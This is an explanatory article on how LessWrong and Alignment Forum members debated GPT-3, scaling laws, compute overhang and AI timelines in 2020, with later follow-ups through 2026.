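# How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum Reacted to GPT-3, May to December 2020

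## GPT-3 and the forums that discussed it

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to build AI as capable as people and make it benefit everyone, developed the model. It described GPT-3 in a paper in late May 2020 and let a small number of people use it from June. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and could attempt many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do.

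Most newspapers wrote about how human GPT-3's prose looked. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are two linked websites where many members had worried for years about advanced AI, and people there argued more about what would come next. GPT-3 was much better than smaller networks, so they asked whether a still bigger one would be better again, and who would build it. They also asked whether alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, had been preparing for the wrong kind of machine.

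### Prediction, loss and computation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often parts of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports about 1.4 tokens per word in the web pages it used. The model uses the tokens so far to assign each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

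Training needs no human labels, because the right answer is the token that comes next in the text. If the model gave that token probability p, its error on the token is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1, 0.69 when p is one half, and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The loss is the average of these errors. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss.

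A loss is hard to interpret directly, so researchers often raise e to the power of the loss. The result, called perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. On the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of text older than the modern internet, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 and GPT-3 had 20.5.

The computation used to train GPT-3 can be estimated from its size and the amount of text it trained on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, making six in all. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so training took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. The usual unit is the petaflop/s-day, the computation done in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them.

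### What OpenAI built

GPT-3 was mainly a scaled-up version of GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the same architecture with one change to attention, the mechanism by which the network draws on earlier tokens. In alternate layers, GPT-3 draws mainly on nearby tokens.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2019 | May 2020 |
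| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | 40 GB | 570 GB of filtered web pages, plus books, Wikipedia and other curated text |
| Training computation | tens of petaflop/s-days | about 3,640 petaflop/s-days |
| Access | full model public from November 2019 | on request, through OpenAI's servers, from June 2020 |

The largest earlier model of the same general type had 17 billion parameters. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to see the effect of size alone. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a later meeting found it remarkable that GPT-3's new abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

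### Few-shot learning

The paper's title refers to a way of getting a model to do a task. The user writes a prompt, a text for the model to continue, and puts a few finished examples of the task in it. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3*, illustrated the idea with capital cities, which in compressed form might look like this:

> France: Paris. Spain: Madrid. Lithuania: Vilnius. Brazil:

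The most likely continuation is "Brasília". Nobody has told the model that the task is about capitals, and none of its parameters has changed. The examples only make this continuation much more probable than the others. The method is called one-shot when the prompt contains a single example, and zero-shot when it contains only an instruction.

The standard method in 2020 was fine-tuning, which meant further training an existing model on examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and produces a specialised model. A few-shot prompt for GPT-3 usually held between 10 and 100 examples, since prompt and answer together had to fit into 2,048 tokens, and writing one required no technical skill beyond typing.

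Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on a set of trivia questions without letting it look anything up. It answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score was higher than that of any fine-tuned model working under the same restriction. GPT-3 did worse on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, where it scored 29.9% and a fine-tuned model had scored 36.6%. It was also barely better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

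Brown and colleagues also left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples in a prompt or only recognises one it met in training. They thought the answer probably depended on the task, since translation must be learned in training, while unscrambling the letters of a word looked more like new learning. Much of the forum argument was about this question, because a machine that picks up new tasks from a handful of examples is a far bigger step than one that retrieves old ones.

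### Scaling laws

OpenAI had a reason to expect that the larger model would work. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, and measured the loss of each. The results fell close to a smooth curve. A scaling law is a fitted formula of this kind, for how loss falls as parameters, data or computation grow. For parameters, with plenty of data and training time, theirs was

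L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and L the loss. The exponent is small, so progress is slow but regular. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which is a 5% reduction whether the model is tiny or huge. Putting in the sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 gives losses of about 2.3 and 1.6, a fall of 30% for a 117-fold increase. (That is only an illustration, since GPT-3 did not train for as long as the formula assumes.) Data and computation had similar laws, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050.

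Two other findings by Kaplan and colleagues shaped what OpenAI did next. They found that changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. They also calculated that a laboratory with ten times as much computation should make its model about five times larger but train it on only about twice as much text. OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, which was very large for the amount of text it was trained on.

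GPT-3 was also a test of the trend, since its models extended the curve for computation by two more orders of magnitude. Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from the trend.

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not the abilities people care about, such as arithmetic or translation. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide what look like qualitative changes, and the GPT-3 paper has an example. In the LAMBADA test, a model must supply the last word of a passage. Putting worked examples in the prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%, but raised GPT-3's from 76% to 86%. No one could have predicted that reversal from the loss curve. So two people in 2020 could accept the same scaling law and still disagree completely about what a model a hundred times larger could do.

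### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is a community blog about how to reason well. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, it grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and others started in 2006. Yudkowsky moved to the new site in 2009 and seeded it with a long series of daily essays. Activity declined in 2015 and 2016, and a team under Oliver Habryka relaunched the site in 2017.

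The same team built the Alignment Forum, which Habryka (2018) presented in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* as a hub for technical alignment research. It opened on 29 October 2018 with 50 to 100 members, many of them at OpenAI, DeepMind and a few research institutes. Only members could post there directly, but every post also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could reply, so a hobbyist and an OpenAI researcher could end up in the same comment thread. Members could also promote good LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum.

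Concern about AI was present on LessWrong from the start. Yudkowsky had been working on AI safety before the site existed and, according to *History of Less Wrong*, began teaching rationality partly to find and train people who could do that research. By 2020 many regular readers took it for granted that machines would one day outthink people and that this could go very badly, though their estimates of when varied. In the LessWrong thread *GPT-3 Fiction Samples*, one commenter recalled having already put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) at perhaps 20% within 20 years. They felt a surge of alarm at GPT-3, then decided it was mostly unwarranted because the model was about what one should have expected after GPT-2.

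When people on these sites discussed AI, they usually had in mind an agent, a system that has a goal and acts on the world to achieve it. In the standard thought experiment, someone tells a powerful AI to make paperclips, and it does so at the expense of everything else. The Alignment Forum's opening series also emphasized agents. *Embedded Agency* dealt with agents that must reason about a world they are part of, and *Value Learning* dealt with how a machine might come to pursue what people want.

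GPT-3 did not fit this picture well. It continued text and then stopped, and it seemed to have absorbed a good deal about what people mean because people write about it. *Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer?*, a post on the neighbouring Effective Altruism Forum, concluded optimistically that paperclip-style disasters might not be very hard to avoid. Few members had expected text prediction to be the route to general intelligence. At OpenAI, Brown and colleagues wrote that pure prediction would probably reach its limits and need help from another method, such as learning goals from human feedback.

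### From May to December 2020

The first reactions were to the paper alone. In *May 2020 News*, Gwern (2020) published a long commentary on GPT-3 and scaling that later became an essay on the scaling hypothesis, the claim that ever larger networks will lead to general intelligence. nostalgebraist, an enthusiastic GPT-2 user who had built a chatbot on it, found the paper disappointing.

On 11 June OpenAI opened an API, which lets a customer's software send a prompt to OpenAI's computers and get a continuation back. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described it as a free private beta that would initially last two months. People had to apply for access. OpenAI had held back the full GPT-2 model for nine months for fear of misuse and then published it, so hobbyists could run it on their own machines. It did not publish GPT-3. In its announcement,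 OpenAI (2020) explained that selling access would pay for research, that few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and that it could cut off a customer who misused the API but could not recall a published model.

In July, people with access posted poems, parodies and working web pages that GPT-3 had written from a description in English. Willison (2020), in *18th July 2020*, linked to an article on tempering expectations and mentioned the "ridiculously cool demos" coming out of the invite-only service. Within two weeks the BBC, *Wired* and the *New York Times* had run stories. The forums also saw many posts that month, including Andy Jones's on whether much more powerful models were already affordable, and a series of experiments with prompts.

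From August to December, forum members wrote more about forecasting, with longer posts on how much computation advanced AI would need and when someone would pay for it. Access to GPT-3 remained limited throughout. On 22 September, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft and mentioned tens of thousands of applications for the API. In mid-December, Dale (2020) still warned in *GPT-3*, an industry column, that the waiting list was presumably long. OpenAI did not remove the list until 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021).

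Most people who wrote about GPT-3 in 2020 had never prompted it directly. A few used some version of the model through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. The rest relied on other people's samples, especially the large collection that Gwern generated through the beta and published with advice on writing prompts.

Samples like these could show what GPT-3 was capable of but not how often it failed, and people naturally shared their best results. Dale described the usual practice as running the same prompt several times and keeping the best output. The *Guardian* assembled an article credited to GPT-3 from the best parts of eight attempts. For fiction, Gwern reported that about one GPT-3 sample in five was worth showing, compared with one in a hundred for GPT-2. Failures were also hard to interpret, because readers without access to the model could not reword the question and try again.

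## The scaling hypothesis and the case against it

Gwern made the fullest argument for scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, and nostalgebraist (2020) made the most detailed case against it in a review titled *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. Both knew GPT-2 well. Gwern had used it to write poetry, compose music and play a little chess, and nostalgebraist ran his chatbot on it. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, summarised their disagreement in *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020). He broadly trusted both on AI and did not know enough to say who was right.

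Supporters and critics of the scaling hypothesis agreed that GPT-3 was a much larger version of an old design and that larger models predict text better, but they disagreed about whether better prediction would amount to more intelligence at any scale people could afford.

### Gwern's argument

Gwern started from the claim that predicting text perfectly requires understanding what the text is about. He traced what a network learns as its error falls, measuring the error in bits per character. (The losses given so far are in nats, which use natural logarithms instead of base 2. One bit is 0.69 nats.) A program that guesses each character at random has an error of 8 bits. Learning that *e* is more common than *z*, and how often spaces occur, reduces this to about 5. Learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4, and learning which words occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington",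 reduces it to under 3. Between 1 and 2 bits, the output sounds human for a few sentences. People have an error of about 0.7 bits.

The figures are only illustrative, but the order in which a network learns things matters. Spelling comes up in every line, so a network learns it early and its error falls a lot. The remaining skills are harder to learn and rarely needed. Knowing whether to call Janelle, who is eating ice cream, "he" or "she" lowers the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering ten sentences later that someone is dead lowers it by far less. So a model that closed the last small gap with people would need logic, physical common sense and a grasp of people's motives, because it would already have learned everything easier.

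Gwern's next premise was that the loss would keep falling. He had thought the curves were starting to bend and that going past 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify, but GPT-3's loss was still close to the trend.

The remaining premise is that a large network would learn general methods even when it could memorise. Gwern used addition as an example. A table of tens of thousands of memorised sums takes up less room in a network than a method for adding, so a small network trained on little text will memorise. But the table has to grow with the text, and the internet contains so many sums that the most compact way to predict them is to add. He explained few-shot learning in the same way. Web text contains so many slightly different tasks that a general method for picking up tasks takes up less room than a separate method for each one.

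He drew what he called the strong scaling hypothesis from these premises. It holds that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak form, which he attributed to DeepMind, researchers must still invent the right algorithms one by one, roughly like the parts of a brain, but can then make each one larger.

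Gwern had always found his own starting point, the argument from perfect prediction, "too much like a magic trick", since many methods would produce intelligence given an impossibly large computer. He also thought reasoning might matter so rarely in text that a model would need more text than exists to learn it. A network might never do more than absorb facts, or its design might be wrong. GPT-3 persuaded him that these obstacles were not decisive, because it had picked up new abilities at a cost of a few million dollars. He did not claim to know which abilities would come next, and he knew of nobody who did.

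### Putting numbers on it

To estimate how far there was to go, Gwern used the formula that Brown and colleagues had fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller versions:

L(C) = 2.57 × C^−0.048

Here C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days.

| Training computation | C | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 3.64 million | 1.24 |
| 2.2 million times GPT-3 | about 8 billion | 0.86 |

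The 0.86 is his guess at human-level loss, which he took to be half of GPT-3's. If the computation in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, a model would reach that loss in 2027. He called this an irresponsible extrapolation and said most people expected the trend to break down soon. He also estimated that a training run of that size would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020, and would cost about $1 billion in 2038 if the cost of a given level of performance kept halving every 16 months.

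Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the two figures appear to be in different units. He got 3.3 bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity, which was about 10, while the 1.73 seems to be in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.3, and GPT-3 lowered it by about a quarter. If anything, the correction strengthens his argument. He had asked what a further 30% reduction might bring, when 50% had already brought so much. In matching units, a thousandfold increase in computation would lower the loss by 28%, slightly more than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

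The estimate of human-level loss is a bigger problem. Gwern inferred it from a few perplexity figures, such as 3.0 for GPT-3 and an unsourced 1 to 2 for people on the LAMBADA test. But halving a perplexity subtracts 0.69 from the loss rather than halving it. If people have half GPT-3's perplexity, their loss is about 1.04, and the formula implies that matching them would take roughly 40,000 times GPT-3's computation instead of 2.2 million times.

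His other figure for human performance was 0.7 bits per character. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits per token, and a token is about four characters long, so GPT-3 was already at about 0.6 bits per character. The texts were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that GPT-3 had roughly matched people at average prediction while making mistakes that no person would make. This could happen if a model is better than people at recalling names and stock phrases but worse at reasoning. It also weakens the inference from human-level loss to human-level understanding, because an average does not show where the errors are.

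### "A disappointing paper"

nostalgebraist was disappointed in the paper more than in the model. In his view GPT-2 had been an advance because it showed how much a transformer, the type of network behind all these models, could gain from sheer size, at a time when people did not know this. Other groups had since built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 made the same point with a bigger number.

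He was also unconvinced by the claim in the title, that language models are few-shot learners. If GPT-3 picks up a task from its prompt, more examples should keep helping. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, one example did better than none, and after that the line was nearly flat. (He had missed another graph, in which larger models gained more from extra examples. He found it more impressive but did not change his mind.)

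The arithmetic tests puzzled him most. OpenAI gave 50 solved sums to GPT-3 before each new one. He reasoned that if the model had learned ordinary addition from its training text, it should need hardly any examples, because they would only show that the task was addition. Alternatively, GPT-3 might have a general ability to work out the rules of any formal system from examples. He thought that would be astonishing in a language model, and he doubted that OpenAI's researchers believed it. He later suggested testing this by inventing a false arithmetic, with the symbols redefined, and seeing whether GPT-3 could learn it about as well as the real one.

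One result did impress him. Given the definition of "farduddle" (to jump up and down very fast), GPT-3 used the word sensibly in a sentence. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 succeeded in all six attempts at this kind of task but did not study it further, though it measured some 40 less interesting tasks in detail.

In the comments, nostalgebraist discussed the graphs of test score against model size. In his reading, the curves for many tests, including several of reading comprehension and one of common-sense physics, were mostly flat by 175 billion parameters and still well below the scores of fine-tuned models. On other tests, the scores varied too erratically to show a trend. Results on translation and a few other tests looked better. He concluded that few-shot prompting was not on course to reach human-level performance, and that anyone with a practical task should spend a few days preparing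 examples and fine-tune a model on them.

### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, a regular writer on AI forecasting, answered that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that scaling up the same design would bring more impressive and more general abilities, and that OpenAI had now confirmed it. This is a fair reply to the charge that GPT-3 was nothing new, because although many people had suspected that scaling would keep working, it might have stopped working at 20 billion parameters. In another comment, the writer reported that their confidence that language models could be scaled up had risen from 60% to 90%.

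The commenter dxu asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model of 175 billion parameters before seeing the results. He said he would have expected better scores along the existing trends, with fine-tuning still ahead. dxu thought this was too vague to test, and that a critic who predicts nothing definite can call any result unsurprising. dxu also read the graphs differently. GPT-3's arithmetic had been close to useless up to about 7 billion parameters and had then improved quickly, so a task with a flat curve might be one the model was about to master. nostalgebraist thought this was a good point at first, but after looking at the graphs again he decided that most of the supposed jumps were noise.

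Eight model sizes were too few to settle this. *Predictions for GPT-N*, which tried to extrapolate all 63 of the paper's benchmarks, warned that the uncertainty was large for this reason. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* grouped the tests into categories and found that most categories improved in a roughly straight line and at similar rates. That is evidence against a general plateau, though a category average can hide individual tests that have stopped improving.

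Gwern objected instead that bad prompts and the way GPT-3 splits text into tokens had lowered its scores. Some evidence for the complaint about prompts soon followed. One of the flat curves was for judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where GPT-3 had scored at about chance. Matt Brockman, a GPT-3 user, closed half the gap on this task just by rewording the prompt, which suggests that the poor result was partly due to OpenAI's prompt.

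This weakens nostalgebraist's reading of the curves, but it supports his complaint that the paper was a poor way to find out what GPT-3 could do. He later stood by most of his review, but withdrew the remark that the paper was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020. He also admitted that he had taken few-shot prompting for a demonstration. It had not occurred to him that OpenAI meant people to use the model that way, and the API surprised him.

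### When the text runs short

Kaplan and colleagues had themselves noticed that their scaling laws could not all hold indefinitely. One law predicted a loss about 11% lower for each tenfold increase in computation. But the recommended way to use that computation required only about twice as much text, and by the law for data, doubling the text can lower the loss by only about 6%. Eventually, the first law would predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. The researchers estimated that this would happen near 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's computation, and warned that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

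In *the scaling inconsistency* (November 2020), nostalgebraist drew on a newer OpenAI paper to explain what was probably going on. He compared the training text to a quarry and the model to the machinery that works it. A small model extracts only part of what each piece of text has to offer, so it makes sense to spend money on a larger one, but no model can extract more than the text contains. GPT-3 was already getting nearly all it could from its text on the first reading, and from then on the way to lower the loss would be to use more text.

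He said explicitly that this did not refute the scaling hypothesis, but it made him doubt that text alone would take models much further. GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens, and he took Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, to hold 410 billion, which seemed to him close to all the text there was. He thought a noticeably smarter GPT-4 would probably have to learn from images or other material as well. One commenter disagreed, arguing that GitHub, where programmers store and discuss their code, touches on nearly everything people do and could teach a model to reason just as well. In addition, the 410 billion tokens were only what OpenAI had kept from Common Crawl after heavy filtering, and the full archive was much larger.

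DeepMind revised the laws in 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that text should grow in step with model size. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same computation. Their formula was

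L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Putting in GPT-3's figures gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25, or about 2.0. The shortage of text cost GPT-3 four times as much as its limited size did. nostalgebraist was therefore right that data would become the limit, and it had happened sooner than he thought, since OpenAI could have had a better model for the same money by making it smaller and training it on more text.

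The 1.69 is a floor. It stands for the part of text that no amount of training can make predictable, such as which of two equally good words a writer happens to choose. Gwern's formula has no such term, so its loss falls towards zero as computation grows, as if a large enough model could foresee every word. With a floor the outlook for loss is much more modest. A thousand times GPT-3's computation, divided in the best way between size and text, lowers the loss from about 2.0 to about 1.8, a fall of roughly a tenth where Gwern had 28%. His human level of 0.86 is out of reach for people and machines alike. (DeepMind used different text and tokens, so the two sets of figures do not match exactly, but the gap is too wide for that to explain.)

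Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, interpreted the new result as a change in how to scale models. He wrote that the scaling curves had still not bent. He predicted that developers would stop adding parameters to models of GPT-3's type and instead train them on more text, making PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, the peak in parameter count.

### Would larger models be smarter?

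By then nostalgebraist had found a clearer way to put the disagreement. He wrote *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) in July 2021 and posted it unfinished that November. It breaks the enthusiasts' argument into four claims:

1. Loss will keep falling with more computation and data, without any new ideas.
2. It may fall all the way to the true randomness of text.
3. A model that good at prediction would have a large share of all human abilities.
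4. Models get smarter fast enough along the way for this to matter.

He accepted everything except how quickly intelligence would improve with more computation. The scaling laws are important if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the computation, but only a curiosity if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times. Gwern had worried about the same thing, but he thought GPT-3 settled the question because it was plainly smarter than GPT-2.

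nostalgebraist did not find this plain. On most tests GPT-3 with a prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model 500 times smaller. Either the prompts were hiding most of what GPT-3 could do, or all that extra size had added little. After reading tens of thousands of samples from models of various sizes, he thought that a larger model went on for longer before it wrote something senseless, and that the nonsense was just as bad when it came. He forecast that future language models would be very useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning more often, and "little will come of it". A note he added before posting mentioned early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which some abilities had appeared abruptly at around 100 billion parameters. He had written the draft without knowing of them.

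The forecast about reasoning was wrong. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, asks whether the permanent of a grid of numbers is fundamentally harder to compute than its determinant. The determinant takes a manageable number of additions and multiplications, and the proofs show that the permanent does not. Both companies also supplied versions that a computer can check line by line, a test that text which merely sounds like reasoning would fail. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called the result the year's most important in computational complexity so far.

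Such proofs do not show that text prediction was enough, though, because developers now also train their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its output succeeds, for example when a program runs or an answer is correct. In 2020 Gwern had called GPT "not the whole picture, but a big part", and imagined reinforcement learning on top of a large predictive model. nostalgebraist had allowed that language models might one day be components of a general intelligence. Nobody has run the experiment they were arguing about, which would test a model of today's size trained only to predict text.

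Gwern's premise that loss would keep falling has held up well. OpenAI (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a record of how well its models predict the company's own code before any reinforcement learning. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated from these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, so larger runs are probably not the whole explanation, and OpenAI may have found better training methods.

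Researchers still disagree about how well loss measures a model's ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI's leaders suggested perplexity in late November as a measure for agreed limits on how capable AI may become. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now at Anthropic, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, presumably because that can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text.

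## Overhang and timelines

In July 2020 Andy Jones argued on LessWrong that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 was already affordable, and that Google, Facebook and others would start such projects within months. Over the rest of the year Daniel Kokotajlo explored what would follow if advanced AI was close.

### What an overhang is

Jones used "overhang" to mean a situation where people have been able to build transformative AI for quite some time but have not done so because nobody has realised it is possible. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. The worry is that the first serious attempt would then produce something far more capable than anyone had prepared for.

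People used "overhang" for several kinds of gap. In a hardware overhang, existing chips could train a much more powerful model. A laboratory must also be able to afford those chips, and Jones's argument was mostly about unspent money.

Gwern described a further gap, which he called the neural net overhang, between the computation needed to train a network and the much smaller amount needed to run it. GPT-3 needs a third as much computation per token to run as it did to train, so the computation that trained it would be enough for it to process 900 billion tokens, or more than a billion pages. Anyone with the computers to train a human-level model could run a great many copies of it as soon as training ended.

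The commenter ChristianKl found this reassuring, because a model so expensive to train cannot quickly retrain itself into something better. Gwern replied that it would not need to retrain from scratch, since it could pick up new tasks from a prompt, and developers could compress it into a much smaller model or use it to speed up the training of the next one. He also estimated that a Go program becomes several hundred rating points stronger if the hardware that trained it runs copies of it to search ahead. This estimate is the most relevant to ChristianKl's objection, since the other shortcuts mostly make an existing ability cheaper or more widely available.

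### Jones's estimate

Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million in computation and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, which he rounded to $100 billion a year in total. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product that he thought would take much longer to reach the market. He therefore found it entirely plausible that a company would spend a billion dollars on a language model once executives stopped thinking of the field as speculative research.

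The $5 million figure assumed V100 chips, which cost $10,000 each and perform 30 trillion operations a second. Spread over a year of use, the purchase price comes to about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. Jones thought the minimum cost was nearer $25, based on a $1,000 graphics card running its specialised circuits at full speed. He doubted that anyone could get that low in practice, because GPT-3 would otherwise have appeared much sooner.

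Multiplying these prices by GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days gives the following costs.

| Training computation | Petaflop/s-days | At $1,000 each | At $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 364,000 | $364 million | $9.1 million |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 3.64 million | $3.6 billion | $91 million |

A hundredfold increase fits within $1 billion even at the higher price. Jones gave $1 billion for a thousandfold increase too, but he had rounded the run down to one million petaflop/s-days. To do it for $1 billion, a company would have had to pay less than about $275 per petaflop/s-day. That was not far-fetched. The price that Lukas Finnveden used in December, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, works out at $360, which would make the thousandfold run cost $1.3 billion. (All of these are multiples of computation. A model with a hundred times as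 many parameters would cost more than a hundred times as much, because it would also need more text.)

One commenter objected that researchers train a model many times with different settings, so the real cost must be higher. Gwern answered that OpenAI seemed to have trained the full GPT-3 only once. OpenAI had found test questions in the training text but decided that training the model again would cost too much.

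### Possible obstacles

Money was not the only thing a larger model would need, and Jones went through the other possible limits. One was the scaling laws themselves, which might break down soon after GPT-3. Another was text. He assumed that the amount needed would grow with the square root of computation, so a thousandfold run would want about 10 trillion tokens. The world's 130 million books alone would hold more words than that, and he expected a company with such a budget to be able to collect them. (DeepMind's 2022 work supported the square-root rule.)

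He was less sure about networking, because connecting 500,000 chips is a different challenge from connecting 500. He thought engineers could design around the problem, but testing their designs might take longer than a few months. The supply of chips was also tight. GPT-3 had used about 1% of what Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, sold to data centres in a quarter. A run a hundred times larger would take a whole quarter's sales, and several companies attempting one together could exhaust the supply.

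Jones worried less about competition and running costs. No patent protects a trained model, so rivals might drive profits towards zero, but he thought many companies would still invest because there was enough human work to replace. GPT-3 could write about 500 pages for a dollar. A model that cost a thousand times as much to run would write a page for $2, which is still cheap compared with paying a person to write it.

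The list is a good argument that a much larger model was possible, but a weaker one for "timelines measured in months", because by Jones's own account the chips and the networking could each have taken longer.

### Means and conviction

A commenter asked why Google, which had invented the transformer, had not already trained such a model privately. Gwern answered that Google's two AI laboratories had the means but did not believe in scaling. In Gwern's view, Google Brain was too practical and built large models mostly when it could use them in products like Google Translate, while DeepMind expected to reproduce the brain's abilities one module at a time. Others doubted that GPT-3 would change many minds. One pointed to carmakers, who had been slow to switch to electric cars even though they could have seen at any time in the previous 15 years that these were the future.

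Nine months later, in 2021, Jones called his own post "shrill". He had assumed his strong reaction to GPT-3 was fairly typical, but he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to move into AI safety because of it. He still thought companies could afford far larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets was apparently much harder than he had expected. He now thought a hundredfold increase within 18 months was very unlikely, though he saw a substantial chance of a tenfold one.

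Gwern wrote that year that no one at the relevant companies truly believed in scaling yet. By then DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. According to its paper, DeepMind trained the model in November and December 2020, only four months after Jones's post, but did not announce it until December 2021. Gwern's description of DeepMind was therefore out of date within months, and the commenter who suspected private models had a point. However, Gopher used only about 1.6 times as much computation as GPT-3, far less than the jump Jones had feared.

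By 2022 Gwern thought that both laboratories had moved enormously towards scaling, and that organisational constraints were now probably a bigger obstacle than disbelief. Google's PaLM, announced that April, used about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3, and that Google's Gemini Ultra, announced that December, used more than a hundred times as much. The hundredfold increase took almost three and a half years.

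### Drawing the forecasts

GPT-3 changed some people's forecasts abruptly. In the summer of 2020, one reader of its fiction reported moving from a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years to 50% within 10. Another had been struck that GPT-3 inferred from its prompt that it should write Harry Potter parodies in different styles, which seemed to require some kind of reasoning.

In August, *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020) invited LessWrong readers to draw their probabilities year by year. The combined forecast, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047. Individual forecasts varied widely, partly because people used different methods.

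The commenter datscilly started with an estimate based only on the age of AI research, which began in 1956. If 2020 was a random point between the start of the field and human-level AI, the probability of reaching human-level AI within t years is t / (t + 64), which gives 25% by about 2041 and 50% by 2084. Someone replied that researcher-years could be counted instead of calendar years. Because most AI research was recent and the field was growing quickly, the total would double, and the probability would reach 50%, much sooner.

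Ethan Perez instead asked whether existing methods would be enough. He gave a 3/4 chance of a language model as good as a person, then 2/3 for adding vision and 1/2 for adding the ability to act. Multiplied together, these give a 25% chance that existing methods would be enough, in which case he expected general intelligence around 2029. Otherwise, he assumed AI would need breakthroughs that nobody could date, so he spread the other 75% evenly over the coming decades and left some of it for after 2100. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* noted that several people had given a non-trivial probability to reaching general intelligence by scaling up GPT-3.

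Kokotajlo's forecast was the earliest, with a median in late 2034 and a 39% chance before 2030. It depended on the overhang. If AI needed less than 100,000 times more computation, he thought existing hardware and money could supply it, probably within about five years. If it needed more than ten million times, it would have to wait for new ideas. The date would depend on somebody organising a huge project only if the requirement fell in the narrow range between the two. Ben Pace thought Kokotajlo had neglected how long large projects take and how often they go wrong, and Kokotajlo admitted that he had probably not allowed enough for that.

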